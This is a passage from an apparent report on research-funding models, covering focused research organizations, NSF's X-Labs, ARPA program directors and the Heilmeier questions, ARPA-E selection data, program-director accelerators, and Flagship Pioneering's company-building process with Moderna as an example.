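E11 Bio aims to make mapping the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper, but in late 2025 Marblestone and Gamick still described it as building the imaging system. Forest Neurotech is developing a brain-computer interface that uses ultrasound and is less invasive than implants placed deep in the brain. Early on, it arranged to use ultrasound chips from Butterfly Network, which Marblestone and Gamick say saved it months of work. That was a good decision by its leaders, but it doesn't show whether the interface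 will help patients.

Correa cites two other results from FROs: the largest map yet made of how drugs interact with their targets in the body, and a global atlas for a method of removing carbon dioxide by making seawater more alkaline. He helped champion the FRO idea in 2020, so he is not a neutral judge. A dataset's size is also a poor guide to its value. The map will have been worth making if it leads chemists to a new use for an old drug, even if somebody soon builds a larger one.

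Marblestone and Gamick don't identify any FRO that has failed. If ten projects each had an 80% chance of success, the chance of all ten succeeding would be only about 11%, and ambitious research is usually riskier than that. Many of these organizations are young, so it may be too soon for failures to show. As each one ends, Convergent could help other funders a lot by publishing its original goals, spending and results, even when the results are disappointing.

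Another test will be whether anyone maintains an FRO's work after the FRO ends. Convergent asks teams to plan from the start whether a foundation, a government or a company should do this in the long run. A dataset that nobody maintains can become useless within a few years. The first FROs were beginning these transitions in 2025. If another organization is willing to pay to keep a tool going, that is better evidence of its value than anything the original donor says.

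### The American government tries something similar

The US National Science Foundation announced in May 2026 that it would spend $1.5 billion over ten years on X-Labs, independent research organizations with full-time teams. Adam Russell, who has worked at three ARPA agencies, runs the program under Erwin Gianchandani, head of the foundation's technology directorate. Ruiz (2026) interviewed them both in *A New Model for Science Funding*. Russell said he had followed the idea since the early discussions of FROs, and that it appealed to him as a way to "bet on teams rather than bet on projects".

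For the program's robotics topic, the foundation's reviewers give a team's qualifications and structure the same weight as its mission and outcomes, according to Executive Gov's *NSF Opens X-Labs AI for Physical Systems Proposal Call*. That is a big change from the NIH system, where reviewers don't score researchers' expertise. But applicants must submit an eight-page proposal covering their mission, intended results and staff, so a person with no plan would still have little chance.

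Teams that get through receive up to $1.5 million for a first stage, phase zero, which lasts 9 to 12 months. They use this time to refine their technical ideas and decide how to run the organization. Russell said they must also make some technical progress, enough to "take us from disbelief to doubt". The foundation then decides which teams to keep funding. Those teams can receive up to $50 million a year for another two or three years, and the ones that meet their milestones may get more after that.

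Phase zero resembles the British residency, but much more is public about what a team can win. It lets the foundation watch a group work for most of a year before committing a large sum. Each time the foundation spends $1.5 million on a team and then stops funding it, it could avoid a mistake that would have cost a hundred times as much.

A three-year X-Lab award at the maximum rate would total $150 million, three times the upper limit that Marblestone and Gamick gave for an FRO. The $1.5 billion would pay for only nine or ten organizations of that size, or about 50 if the foundation gave each one $30 million in total. With fewer, larger awards, choosing the right leaders would matter more, and it would be harder to learn anything general from the results.

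The rules also affect who can lead an X-Lab. X-Labs must be able to make decisions "in days not weeks", as Smith (2026), in *NSF Unveils $1.5B X-Labs Program to Accelerate Breakthrough Science, Quantum Innovation*, reported from the official notice. They must also control their own staffing, partnerships and intellectual property. A full-time professor would find it hard to qualify, so leaders will probably come from industry or take long leave from a university. They should have the freedom that FRO founders have, but they would take a large personal risk for a first stage that may last only nine months.

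FROs exist to make public goods, whereas NSF wants X-Labs to develop technology into commercially viable platforms that are ready for private investment. An earlier plan by Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, put more emphasis on basic science. rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding* summarizes his proposal for 20 laboratories with $10 million to $50 million a year each. NSF's version restores the market test at the end, which will make success easier to recognize but will also push teams away from projects like the membrane survey, which would be widely useful but unprofitable.

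All payments depend on documented progress toward agreed milestones. This could repeat Convergent's problem with targets fixed years in advance, depending largely on how easily teams can renegotiate the milestones. Phase zero should help, because a team can set its main targets after several months of work, when it knows more about what is likely to go wrong.

The program is too new to have results. The first two topics, scientific instruments and quantum systems, opened in May 2026, and NSF announced three more in September. Proposals for the robotics topic were due in January 2027. NSF's X-Labs page listed no awards in late November 2026, and in an interview Ruiz published on December 1, Russell still described what selected teams would receive in general terms.

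### What critics object to

The Federation of American Scientists reports that Pierre Azoulay, one of the economists who studied the Howard Hughes investigators, argued in *Science* that government funding may be the wrong way to expand independent laboratories. Other critics say that DARPA's methods don't suit every kind of research, or that the country already has something like FROs in its national laboratories. Convergent replies to the last point that large institutions can be slow to respond to a new opportunity, and that few outsiders with a good idea can get a large bureaucracy to act on it. That is a fair answer for a small new team, though a national laboratory can keep a tool running for decades.

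University scientists worry more about money. The foundation has canceled or suspended roughly 1,400 grants since early 2025, and the White House proposed cutting its budget by more than half, according to R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund 'generational breakthrough'* (2026). Correa says X-Labs uses the technology directorate's own budget and takes nothing from ordinary research grants. The program also costs less than 2% of the foundation's budget. But this is unlikely to reassure scientists who have just lost a grant, and the directorate could have spent the money on other research.

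Accountability is also a concern. An X-Lab can choose its own staff and partners with little interference, while the administration is seeking more political control over grants. This independence lets a good leader move quickly, but it also makes it harder for the public to see why the leader chose one partner over another. Publishing the milestones and the reasons for each go/no-go decision would partly address this without slowing the teams down.

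One policy specialist told IEEE Spectrum that there isn't good evidence about how different ways of funding research compare, and that X-Labs is a chance to learn. The go/no-go decision would make it possible to compare teams that narrowly pass with teams that narrowly fail, as Activate could do with its finalists. There will be few teams, and those that fail will have lost both the money and the foundation's approval. But all of them will have had a leader, a plan and several months to work on it, so the teams that fail will be a much better comparison group than people who never applied.

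## ARPA program directors and the Brains accelerator: learning to design a research program

A focused research organization employs its whole team, but some problems need people who will never work for the same employer. Suppose our materials scientist now wants to make it cheap to extract lithium from salt water by any method. Membranes, absorbent powders or electric currents might work. The best people on these methods are spread across three universities, a national laboratory and a start-up. She could pay all of them to work toward the same cost target, compare their results every three months and move money toward the methods that are working.

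In a *coordinated research program*, one person chooses and steers several projects at different institutions toward one technical goal. DARPA, which the US government founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, has run programs like this for decades. By 2018 it was spending about $3 billion a year through roughly 100 program managers, or about $30 million each. ARPA-E, the energy agency, had about 15 people in much the same job and called them *program directors*.

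A program director doesn't employ the scientists or do the experiments. One DARPA manager compared the job to conducting an orchestra, because a conductor has to understand every instrument without playing any.

### From first idea to closure

If our scientist joined ARPA-E, she would arrive without a program. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues explain in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018) that directors begin by looking for "white space", a neglected technical area where a modest amount of money could make a big difference. She would hold workshops and ask scientists and companies why lithium extraction is still so expensive. The agency might have hired her hoping she would work on lithium, but she could choose something else.

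She would then pitch a program to the agency's leaders and her fellow directors, who might send her back to explore further. They are supposed to be tough on her. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that several former directors said the worst response to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it. This stage can take up to 18 months, so most directors create only one program.

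A program usually has a target that outsiders can check. In 2010 ARPA-E started a program on storing electricity for the power grid, and it accepted only projects with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Battery companies later adopted that figure as a benchmark.

Next she would choose the teams. At ARPA-E, applicants first send short concept papers, and the agency encourages some of them to write full proposals. Outside experts score the proposals, the applicants reply to criticisms, and the director recommends which ones to fund. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) cites staff as saying that the head of the agency has the final say but nearly always accepts the director's recommendations. A program might give 10 teams $3 million each.

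Directors also make introductions, such as between a chemist and a company that could manufacture her material. Some judge which people will work well together. Robert Taylor, who managed DARPA's work on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, chose a specially assembled team over the defense contractor Raytheon because he thought the team was a better cultural fit.

Once the research starts, the teams report every quarter. *Chapter 7 Program Execution Management*, part of a handbook for program managers, warns that this stage can feel quiet because other people are doing the work, and recommends very regular check-ins and visits. The director can change a team's milestones, budget or deadline. If, after a year, the powder team has met its cost target in the laboratory and the team using electric currents has nothing to show, our scientist might stop the electric-current project and give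 the powder team another $1 million to try its powder on real brine. With an ordinary grant, both teams would normally carry on as planned until their money ran out.

Finally, a research program needs someone to use its results. ARPA-E has staff who help each team plan how to get its technology to market, but the National Academies committee thought this effort needed rethinking. DARPA has an easier time because the armed forces may want what it develops, whereas ARPA-E has no obvious customer in government.

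If a program takes 18 months to design and its projects then run for three years, a director on a single three-year term will leave before the projects finish. Her successor then has to decide whether to stop a project she chose. The successor has less reason to protect it, which is good, but also knows less about why she picked it.

### The eight questions George Heilmeier set

DARPA still assesses proposed programs with eight questions from George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977. The table below applies the questions, as listed in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, to BEEST, a program on batteries for electric cars that ARPA-E launched in 2010. Most of the facts come from Goldstein and Kearney, but the risk and the mid-term test are invented for illustration.

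| Heilmeier's question | Answer for the battery program |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | Make car batteries light and cheap enough for many more people to drive electric cars |
| How do people do it now, and what are the limits? | Lithium-ion battery systems work but cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour |
| What is new, and why should it succeed? | Several approaches at once, including new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium |
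| Who cares? | Drivers would save money, and the country would import less oil and emit less carbon dioxide |
| What are the risks? | A battery that works in the laboratory may wear out quickly in a car |
| What will it cost? | $35 million, shared among 10 teams |
| How long will it take? | About three years for a typical project |
| What are the mid-term and final "exams"? | Mid-term: a small cell survives 500 charges. Final: a full system stores over 200 watt-hours per kilogram and 300 per liter, for $250 per kilowatt-hour or less |

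An outsider could mark the final exam. A 50-kilowatt-hour car battery that just met the target would weigh 250 kilograms and cost $12,500, when such batteries usually cost $40,000 to $60,000. If the goal had been "better batteries", almost any team could have claimed progress, and a director would have found it hard to stop any of them.

The third answer is the least convincing, because trying several approaches doesn't explain why any of them should work. A good director would make each team explain why its own approach should work. The exams may also need to change as the teams learn more, as Convergent Research found when it copied DARPA's fixed milestones.

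The eight questions are a good test of a plan, and someone who can answer them has at least thought clearly about it. But none of them is about who will lead the work. A person could answer all eight well and still be unable to tell an old colleague that his project is over, so an agency has to judge that ability in some other way.

### Why directors come from outside and leave soon

ARPA agencies can hire directors without following the usual civil service rules, so they can move quickly and pay more. They recruit from universities, companies and other parts of government. At DARPA, current managers often spot talented young researchers through their work and encourage them to consider the job. This probably works better than interviews, because the recruiter may have seen how the person handles a technical argument or a failed experiment. It also favors people somebody at DARPA already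 knows.

Program directors usually stay for three to five years. According to the National Academies, the law gives ARPA-E's directors renewable three-year terms and requires them to recommend ending projects that don't meet expectations. Short terms bring in new ideas. They also reduce the temptation to play safe, because someone who can't make a career at the agency has little reason to build a record of respectable, cautious grants. People still want the job, partly because it can lead to a bigger one. Arati Prabhakar, for example, was a program manager at DARPA and later ran the agency.

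The drawback is that a director may leave before anyone knows whether her program succeeded, and its failure won't necessarily hurt her next job application. Azoulay and colleagues think reputation provides some discipline, since other scientists know which directors did well. Those scientists probably do know how a director treated people and ran meetings, but it is harder to believe they can judge her work on a technology whose value will become clear only in 20 years.

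Britain's ARIA has added a step to the role, in which directors set out a broad opportunity space before designing a narrower program within it. This leaves room for good ideas that fit the space but not the program. A later section discusses one of ARIA's programs, Safeguarded AI.

### What DARPA's managers told a researcher

Erica Fuchs, one of Azoulay's co-authors, published a study of DARPA in 2010 based on historical records and interviews with its program managers. She described managers as steering technology mainly through the networks they build. They fly scientists in to brainstorm, introduce people who wouldn't otherwise meet, and have teams present their work to each other. One manager told her the job was to bring together communities that don't naturally talk, give them some latitude and see what comes of it.

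She also found that DARPA's methods changed a great deal with its leaders. In the 1960s and 1990s, it relied more on picking good people and giving them broad instructions. Under Heilmeier, and again under Tony Tether from 2001, it put more weight on milestones and go/no-go reviews. So an organization that says it is copying DARPA could be copying either approach, and only the first is close to backing people before projects.

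Colatat (2015), as summarized by Azoulay and colleagues, found that MIT researchers funded by DARPA were more likely to form new collaborations than those funded by other agencies. This offers some support for the importance of networks. DARPA's managers may have caused the difference, but researchers who enjoy working with new people may also be more attracted to DARPA.

Interviews are a good way to learn how managers spend their time, but they can't show whether the same scientists would have found each other anyway, or whether a different manager would have introduced them to better partners.

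### How ARPA-E directors used reviewers' scores

ARPA-E asks outside experts to score proposals but lets its program directors ignore the scores. Goldstein and Kearney could therefore compare the proposals directors chose with those that scored highest. They studied 1,216 full proposals to 33 programs between 2009 and 2015 and interviewed nine current and former staff. Each proposal had three reviews on average, with scores from 1 to 5, and the agency selected 31% of the proposals.

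For each program, they drew a line that would have admitted, on scores alone, as many proposals as were actually funded. In their data, the battery program funded nine of 74 proposals, so its line falls below the nine highest scores. They call a project "promoted" if it scored below the line but the director funded it.

Of the 165 projects that finished by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted by this measure. The figure would have been zero if directors had followed the average scores exactly, and about 69% if they had ignored them. Their choices were therefore closer to ignoring the ranking than to following it, though an extra point in a proposal's average score still raised its chance of selection by 19 percentage points.

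Directors seemed to like proposals that at least one reviewer loved. If two proposals both averaged 4, one with scores of 4, 4 and 4 and the other with 5, 5 and 2, a director was more likely to fund the second and didn't seem to mind the low score. When Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, the preference for proposals that reviewers disagreed about was no longer statistically significant, but the preference for a high top score became stronger.

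Proposals were also more likely to be selected if reviewers called them "creative", even among proposals with the same average score. This may be a fluke, because the researchers tested 15 words and only 2% of reviews used this one.

Reviewers gave each proposal separate scores for scientific merit, likely impact, the team's qualifications and its management plan, which made up a total. The most surprising finding for anyone interested in backing people is that merit and impact scores helped to predict which proposals directors chose, but qualifications and management scores hardly did. Scores for qualifications varied about as much as scores for merit, so a lack of variation doesn't explain this. Perhaps directors knew the teams and trusted their own judgment of them over the reviewers'. Or perhaps ARPA-E gives individual directors great freedom, and they use it to back ideas.

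### Whether the promoted projects did any worse

By the end of the study, 45% of the finished projects had produced a publication, 42% a patent application and 32% some sign of market interest, such as private investment or a new company. Promoted projects did about as well as the others. The main exception was that projects whose lowest score was unusually low were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

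Goldstein and Kearney conclude that directors took more risks without giving up short-term results. The data are consistent with this, but 165 projects aren't enough to rule out a sizable difference in those results. For patent applications, the estimates are compatible with promoted projects doing anywhere from about 20 percentage points worse to 25 points better. Publications and patents are also a strange way to judge projects meant to transform the energy system over decades, as the researchers acknowledge.

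A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down would have achieved. Suppose 42% of promoted projects led to a patent application, as did 42% of the high-scoring projects that directors funded. If 60% of the rejected high scorers would have led to one, the directors made the agency's results worse, but if only 20% would have, the directors made them better. The study can't distinguish between these cases, so it shows that directors choose differently from reviewers, but not that they choose better. Kearney also works for a firm that invests in some companies that ARPA-E has funded, which gives him an interest in the agency looking good.

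In an earlier paper, *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used the agency's internal records to see how directors manage projects after choosing them. They found that directors change projects often, especially their deadlines, and react more to bad performance than to good. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce early results than others that ended up a similar size. We would expect this if directors can recognize weak projects, but some of these projects may have done badly because losing money disrupted them.

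Stopping or shrinking a project is still less common than letting it grow. Among the 165 finished projects, the average award rose from $2.14 million to $2.38 million, and the average length from 2.2 years to 2.7. The power to end a project may affect how hard teams work even when directors rarely use it, but these figures can't show that.

### Where the ARPA model fits

Azoulay and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits a field that meets three conditions, one of which is a clear mission with measurable goals. An NIH initiative's aim of "revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain" doesn't qualify, because nobody can measure progress toward it.

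The technology should also be at an early stage, when it exists but few people have worked on it. Progress in a technology often follows an S-shaped curve, with slow gains at first, then fast ones, then slow ones again as it approaches its limits. A director can be most useful near the bottom of the curve, where it isn't yet clear which approach will succeed. Once scientists have worked on a technology for decades, further improvements are more likely to be small, and ordinary funding can pay for those.

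Finally, something should be preventing companies from developing good ideas on their own. In energy, a new technology may need an expensive demonstration plant and has to compete with established suppliers from its first day. In medicine, a small company can take a drug through early trials and sell it to a large one, so good ideas are less likely to go undeveloped.

These conditions are sensible, but they come from an argument about why the model should work, not from a comparison of fields where it did and didn't. All four researchers had also taken part in the National Academies review of ARPA-E, two as committee members and two as consultants. They are fairly cautious about the model and warn that giving directors more freedom makes an agency depend more on how good its directors are.

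None of this research shows how a funder can find a good program director. Fuchs studied people who already had the job, as did Goldstein and Kearney, so they couldn't compare directors with candidates the agencies had rejected. A typical ARPA-E director also creates only one program, and if it goes well, the reason could be the director, the subject or luck. Goldstein and Kearney say they would need data on many more decisions by each director to measure how individuals differ.

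Adam Russell, who now runs the X-Labs program, had spent 11 years at ARPA agencies when he helped start ARPA-H, the ARPA for health. He recalls in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that he hadn't appreciated how little anyone knew about what makes an ARPA work.

Agencies could learn more by experimenting with their own practices. In *Advice for New Scientific Funders (ARPA-H, ARIA, NSF TIP, etc.)*, Buck (2022) urges them to vary those practices from the start so that they can later tell what made a difference. Azoulay and colleagues suggest varying the length of directors' terms and how often they review projects. To learn how to pick directors, an agency could have recruiters rate each candidate in writing before hiring anyone, then check years later whether the ratings predicted whose programs did well.

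### Brains tries to teach the job

Ben Reinhardt's nonprofit, Speculative Technologies, thinks there are too few ways to find people who could lead a coordinated research program. Its Brains accelerator looks for scientists and engineers with an ambitious idea and teaches them to turn it into a program. Graduates might take the idea to a funder or apply to be a director at an existing agency.

Brains is part-time and lasts about 15 weeks. The first group took part from January to April 2024 and the second from February to May 2025. Reinhardt (2025) invited applications for 2026 from people with "a deep technical background" and an idea too large for a start-up or an academic laboratory. About 100 people apply each year for 16 places, so applicants are much more likely to get in than at Entrepreneurs First or Activate.

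Fellows learn to develop a program, manage scientific teams and pitch to people who might fund or employ them. They write successive drafts of a two-page proposal and prepare a presentation, and staff rate the fellows throughout. Our materials scientist could arrive thinking that lithium extraction should be cheaper and leave with two pages on which methods to fund, what each team would have to prove and what it would cost. Unlike a director, she would have no money to give the teams, so she couldn't practice choosing between them or stopping one.

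Speculative Technologies has also tried a slower approach. In 2023 it planned a nine-month program for a small group of "field strategists", according to Gitcoin's *Speculative Technologies field strategist cohort* (2023). It has also advertised for program leads, who would work full-time for nine months at $10,000 a month to produce a detailed roadmap and a network of people keen to work on it. They might then run the program for up to five years. This is much closer to an ARPA director's job, but it costs $90,000 in pay per person before anyone knows whether the idea is any good. Brains can try out many more people because its participants keep their jobs.

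Speculative Technologies' *Meet the 2025 Brains Fellows* describes one fellow, Alina Chan, who wanted to build an atlas of research that could cause pandemics. She hoped to work with governments and funders to track and regulate that research. Success for her might mean persuading a government to use the atlas, which is very different from directing ten laboratories. The profile dates from the start of her project, so it doesn't cover whether she found the partners she needed.

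There seem to be no published figures for how many Brains fellows have gone on to get a program, a related job or funding.

### Big if True Science and the German agency SPRIND

The nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy offers a similar accelerator, Big if True Science. It also takes 15 weeks and is part-time and mostly virtual. Two former DARPA program managers, Joshua Elliott and JP Chretien, designed and oversee it, according to *Big if True Science Accelerator (BiTS)*. The accelerator covers exploring a field, refining an idea, designing and running a program, and getting the results into use.

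The listing *Science Accelerator, Big if True* asks fellows for at least 10 hours a week, or 150 hours in total. An ARPA-E director who spends 18 months designing a program full-time works roughly 3,000 hours. A fellow who does the minimum will therefore finish with something closer to a first draft than a program ready to launch. That may be enough for a funder to judge whether the fellow can think like a director.

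In 2025 the accelerator ran a group with SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation. Its ten fellows planned programs costing at least €10 million each, with mentors who included Renee Wegrzyn, the first director of ARPA-H. The fellows were due to present to funders in Berlin that December. SPRIND's head of challenges, Jano Costard, said that alumni would be well placed to lead the agency's future challenges, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Introducing the Inaugural EU Cohort of the Big if True Science Accelerator*. That is much less than a job offer, but it is still an advantage over Brains, because an agency that hires program leaders can watch the candidates at work.

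Renaissance Philanthropy's *BiTS Fellows* gives some idea of what happened to people in the 2025 groups. Jerome Unidad developed a plan for growing biological products in orbit and now works on space biomanufacturing with Renaissance Philanthropy. Since that organization also trained him, backing from an outside funder would be better evidence. Alex Araki, from a group linked to ARIA, planned a way to measure pelvic pain in women with endometriosis and has since founded Artemis FRO. His biography doesn't mention the organization's funding or staff size, which would be more informative than its name.

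Some fellows could already do much of a program director's job before they joined. Jo Melville had developed and managed more than $100 million in grants, partly at ARPA-E. Graham Lederer, from the 2026 group for the Americas, had led a program with DARPA funding. Antonia Schmalz joined the German group while working at SPRIND. It makes sense to admit such people, who may benefit from the mentors and the time to think. But if Schmalz goes on to lead a SPRIND challenge, that would be little evidence that the accelerator finds new program directors.

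### What Brains still had to measure in 2025

After the second Brains group finished, Speculative Technologies offered a University of Pennsylvania student a project evaluating Brains. It considered Brains a success, but said the "true metric" was how many fellows would be leading coordinated research programs two years after they finished. It couldn't know that number yet, because the first group didn't reach the two-year mark until April 2026, and the second will reach it in May 2027.

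The student was to interview at least half of the fellows about how to improve the program and what they had done since, then estimate the program's effect in a report for funders. Interviews should produce useful suggestions, but they are less reliable for counting successes because people who have done well may be more willing to talk. Suppose 8 of the 32 people who entered Brains now lead a program, and all 8 are among the 16 who agree to an interview. The success rate among those interviewed would be 50%, twice the true rate of 25%.

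Dropouts cause a similar problem. Five people left the first group and one left the second, so 26 of the 32 finished. An evaluation that ignored the six who left would miss some of the people the program worked least well for. It would be useful to know why they left, since the program would need quite different changes if they gave up on bad ideas than if they ran out of free evenings.

Speculative Technologies also has the CVs and proposals of the roughly 170 people it turned down over the two years. The student could look up what all of them, and all 32 fellows, are doing now without interviewing anyone. But with numbers this small, if 10% of the rejected applicants went on to lead programs, about a third of the fellows would need to do so for an evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Any difference would also partly reflect Brains's skill at choosing people. To reduce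 that problem, outside experts could rate everyone's original proposal without knowing who got in, and the evaluator could compare fellows with rejected applicants who had similar ratings.

A quicker, more modest test would compare the fellows' first and final drafts. Former program directors could read both in random order, without knowing which was which, and say which programs they would fund. If they consistently preferred the final drafts, the fellows would at least have learned to write a better case, though some would have improved just by spending another three months on it.

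## Flagship Pioneering: developing the idea first and hiring the leader later

Our materials scientist couldn't take her lithium membrane to Flagship Pioneering, because Flagship invests almost entirely in companies it started itself. It is a venture studio near Boston that creates companies, mostly in medicine. Its own scientists look for an idea and test it, and it usually brings in an outside chief executive only when the idea looks good enough to build a company on. Noubar Afeyan founded Flagship in 2000. He is a biochemical engineer who had already built and sold a company that made laboratory instruments.

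Entrepreneurs First picks people and hopes they will find an idea. If Flagship's approach works, a funder doesn't have to guess whether an unproven person can both invent a technology and run a company, because salaried scientists can invent it and an experienced manager can take over later.

### Four stages from a question to a company

Flagship Pioneering's *Process* describes four stages. Most of the costs and team sizes below come from Flagship's December 2019 interview with Afeyan, *Can Breakthrough Innovations Be Made Systematically?* The rest come from *Flagship Pioneering*, a Tsinghua University report by Ma and Hu (2022).

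| Stage | What happens | Who leads | Time and cost | What ends a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | A team imagines new products and asks experts to find fault with them | Flagship's scientists | 3 to 6 months, with no laboratory work | A fatal objection, such as a law of physics |
| Prototype company ("ProtoCo") | Experiments try to prove the idea wrong | A founding team of six or seven | 9 to 12 months, $1 million to $1.5 million | The experiments fail or take too long |
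| New company ("NewCo") | 20 to 30 people develop the technology and plan products | Usually a Flagship partner, as temporary chief executive | About 2 years, $25 million or more | Flagship doesn't think it is ready to stand alone |
| Growth company ("GrowthCo") | The company raises outside money and develops its products | Usually an outside chief executive | No fixed limit | Failed trials, or no more money |

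An exploration starts with a "what if" question about something nobody can do yet. The team works on several answers at once so that its first answer doesn't decide the result. Afeyan says these early ideas are "uniformly bad". Experts from universities and companies explain what is wrong with them, and the team changes an idea or drops it. Afeyan sees no point in proving in a laboratory that something can be done before knowing who would find it useful.

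The experiments in the second stage have to be cheap, which limits the kinds of company Flagship can start. Afeyan rules out laser fusion and space flight because finding out whether an idea works might cost $100 million.

Flagship's own accounts differ on when the outside chief executive arrives. *Process* puts this in the third stage, but Afeyan said it happens when the company separates from Flagship. Recent cases also vary. In January 2026, Flagship Pioneering (2026) announced that Adrian Rawcliffe, who had run another biotechnology company, would take over Etiome from its founding chief executive, Flagship partner Avak Kahvejian. Three months later, Flagship Pioneering (2026) unveiled Serif Biomedicines after five years of development, with Jacob Rubens, another Flagship partner, still in charge.

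### How many ideas survive

According to *Process*, Flagship carries out 80 to 100 explorations a year, starts eight to ten prototype companies and forms six to eight new companies. Using the middle of each range (90, nine and seven), 10% of explorations become prototypes, 78% of prototypes become companies, and about 8% of explorations become companies. These rates are rough because a company formed this year began as an exploration a year or more ago, and teams sometimes merge their ideas.

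Afeyan has given other figures. In 2019 he put the number of explorations at 50 to 100. He told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2025), in *Noubar Afeyan on the Flagship model for ‘entrepreneuring’*, that Flagship launches about 15 prototypes a year and that six or seven of them, about 43%, become companies. If there are still about 90 explorations, 17% become prototypes and 7% become companies.

The overall survival rate is therefore similar in both versions, but they differ on where ideas fail. In the first, expert criticism removes nearly all of them, and most prototypes then succeed. In the second, more than half of the prototypes fail even though experts found no fatal flaw. If the second is closer to the truth, anyone copying Flagship would need a laboratory to find the flaws that experts miss.

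Stopping a project early saves a lot of money. Fifteen prototypes at $1.25 million each cost about $19 million. Turning all 15 into new companies would cost at least $375 million more, and stopping eight or nine before that stage saves more than $200 million of it. But we can't tell from the survival rates whether Flagship stops the right projects, because we don't know what the discarded ones would have achieved, just as we don't know for the proposals that ARPA-E's directors turned down.

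### Why a prototype gets a number

Flagship gives each prototype a number, such as FL63, and names it only if it becomes a new company. Afeyan told Edgecliffe-Johnson that Flagship gives its companies "the indignity of having a number. That way, we can kill them". Margo Georgiadis, who runs the Flagship company Montai Health, gives the same reason in Stanford eCorner's *A Process for Innovation* (2024). She says people at Flagship don't want to fall in love with a company before they have shown that its science works.

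A number may help a little, but the scientists' job security probably matters more. Afeyan points out that ordinary founders depend entirely on one company, so they do whatever they can to keep it going and may avoid asking questions that could end it. A Flagship scientist whose prototype fails can move on to another exploration, which makes it much easier for her to report a bad result.

A research funder could copy this without becoming a venture studio by promising to keep paying the leader of a focused research organization for a year after a failed go/no-go point. She would then have less reason to explain the failure away.

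### Moderna, from the first question to a chief executive

Moderna, the vaccine maker, is Flagship's best-known company. Its products use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The patient's cells make the protein, so Moderna can design a new product by changing the instructions.

In Flagship Pioneering's account, the company began with a meeting in spring 2010 between Afeyan and Robert Langer, a prolific inventor at MIT. Langer wanted to talk about using mRNA to turn adult cells into stem cells, but Afeyan was more interested in whether patients could make their own medicines. He and a colleague, Doug Cole, asked scientists at Harvard and MIT whether this was feasible, and recruited young researchers from a leading RNA laboratory to work on it. They called the project LS18.

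The team needed to know why cells reacted to mRNA as if it were an infection, whether a chemical change could prevent this, and whether an animal would make enough protein to be useful. After three months it had few answers. But nobody had shown that the idea couldn't work, and there was so little earlier research that Flagship could patent almost anything it found. The team then injected animals with different versions of mRNA, and some of the animals began to make small amounts of new proteins.

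Other accounts start earlier, with Harvard biologist Derrick Rossi. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *HSCI-supported research leads to new class of therapeutics* says a seed grant supported his first experiments. According to the Dorchester Reporter's *Plumbing the marvels of ‘mRNA’ in creating vaccines, therapeutics*, Rossi had already injected mice with mRNA for a firefly protein and watched them glow. He took his results to Tim Springer, a scientist and entrepreneur, who wanted to invest and suggested bringing in Langer.

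According to Literary Hub's *On the Intellectual Property Battle Behind the COVID-19 Vaccine*, the three then went to Flagship. Afeyan wanted to be a co-founder as well as an investor and urged them to make protein treatments for rare diseases before working on stem cells. Rossi's institute was willing to license the technology to them.

Afeyan approached Stéphane Bancel about running the company in February 2011. Bancel ran bioMérieux, a French diagnostics company with $2 billion in annual sales, and had turned down earlier offers from Afeyan. Moderna had one staff scientist at the time and had done a single mouse trial, according to Boston Magazine's *Does Moderna Therapeutics Have the NEXT Next Big Thing?* (2013). Afeyan told Bancel that if mRNA worked in people, Moderna could make a new product in weeks and manufacture all its products in one plant. Bancel joined Flagship as a senior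 partner and took a seat on Moderna's board in March, then became chief executive in October.

Moderna, the firm's greatest success, is therefore a poor example of its process. Afeyan said in 2019 that Flagship purposely doesn't look at existing science to find uses for it, but he seems to have done that with Rossi's discovery. Flagship also recruited Moderna's outside chief executive when the company had raised only about $2 million, much earlier than Flagship now says it does this. Flagship still made a valuable contribution, since Afeyan saw a much larger use for mRNA and persuaded a very experienced manager to leave a secure job, but an ordinary venture investor could have done both.

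The pandemic also contributed enormously to Moderna's growth. According to *The Moderna COVID-19 vaccine was the ultimate home run for this biotech* (Confino, 2023), vaccines weren't a major focus for Moderna in 2010, and its revenue in 2019 was only $60.2 million. Two years later, its revenue was $18.5 billion. Moderna was ready because it had already taken nine other mRNA vaccines through early trials, but Flagship couldn't have planned on a pandemic.

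### Rubius and Kaleido

In a 2019 interview, Afeyan gave Rubius Therapeutics as an example of how the process worked. It began in 2013 with the question of whether red blood cells could carry medicines. The exploration team considered several methods and settled on adding genes to the young cells that become red blood cells. In the prototype stage, the team tested about 50 genes and found that the cells could make useful quantities of many proteins. Kahvejian led the new company, which grew to 17 people, and Flagship then recruited executives who had worked at Novartis and Pfizer.

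Rubius later failed. Its treatment didn't work for phenylketonuria, a rare genetic disease, and the company had no more success when it switched to cancer. Two other Flagship companies, Ohana Biosciences and Codiak BioSciences, failed around the same time. Afeyan told Confino that of the recent failures, only Ohana's was caused by weak technology, and that the others had struggled to raise money, although he admitted some uncertainty about Rubius's technology. This is rather generous to Rubius, since its disappointing results gave investors good reason to stop funding it.

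Rubius had apparently passed its early tests fairly. Those tests could show that a red blood cell would make a protein, but only clinical trials, which cost far more than $1.5 million, could show that the protein would help a patient. Cheap early experiments are very useful for the questions they can answer, but a project may pass all of them and still have its main risk ahead of it if that risk is expensive to test.

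Kaleido Biosciences failed for a different reason. It began as prototype VL32 and developed compounds to change gut bacteria. It raised more than $165 million privately and another $75 million when it went public in 2019. During the pandemic, it tested one compound on people with COVID-19 without asking the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the permission required for a drug trial.

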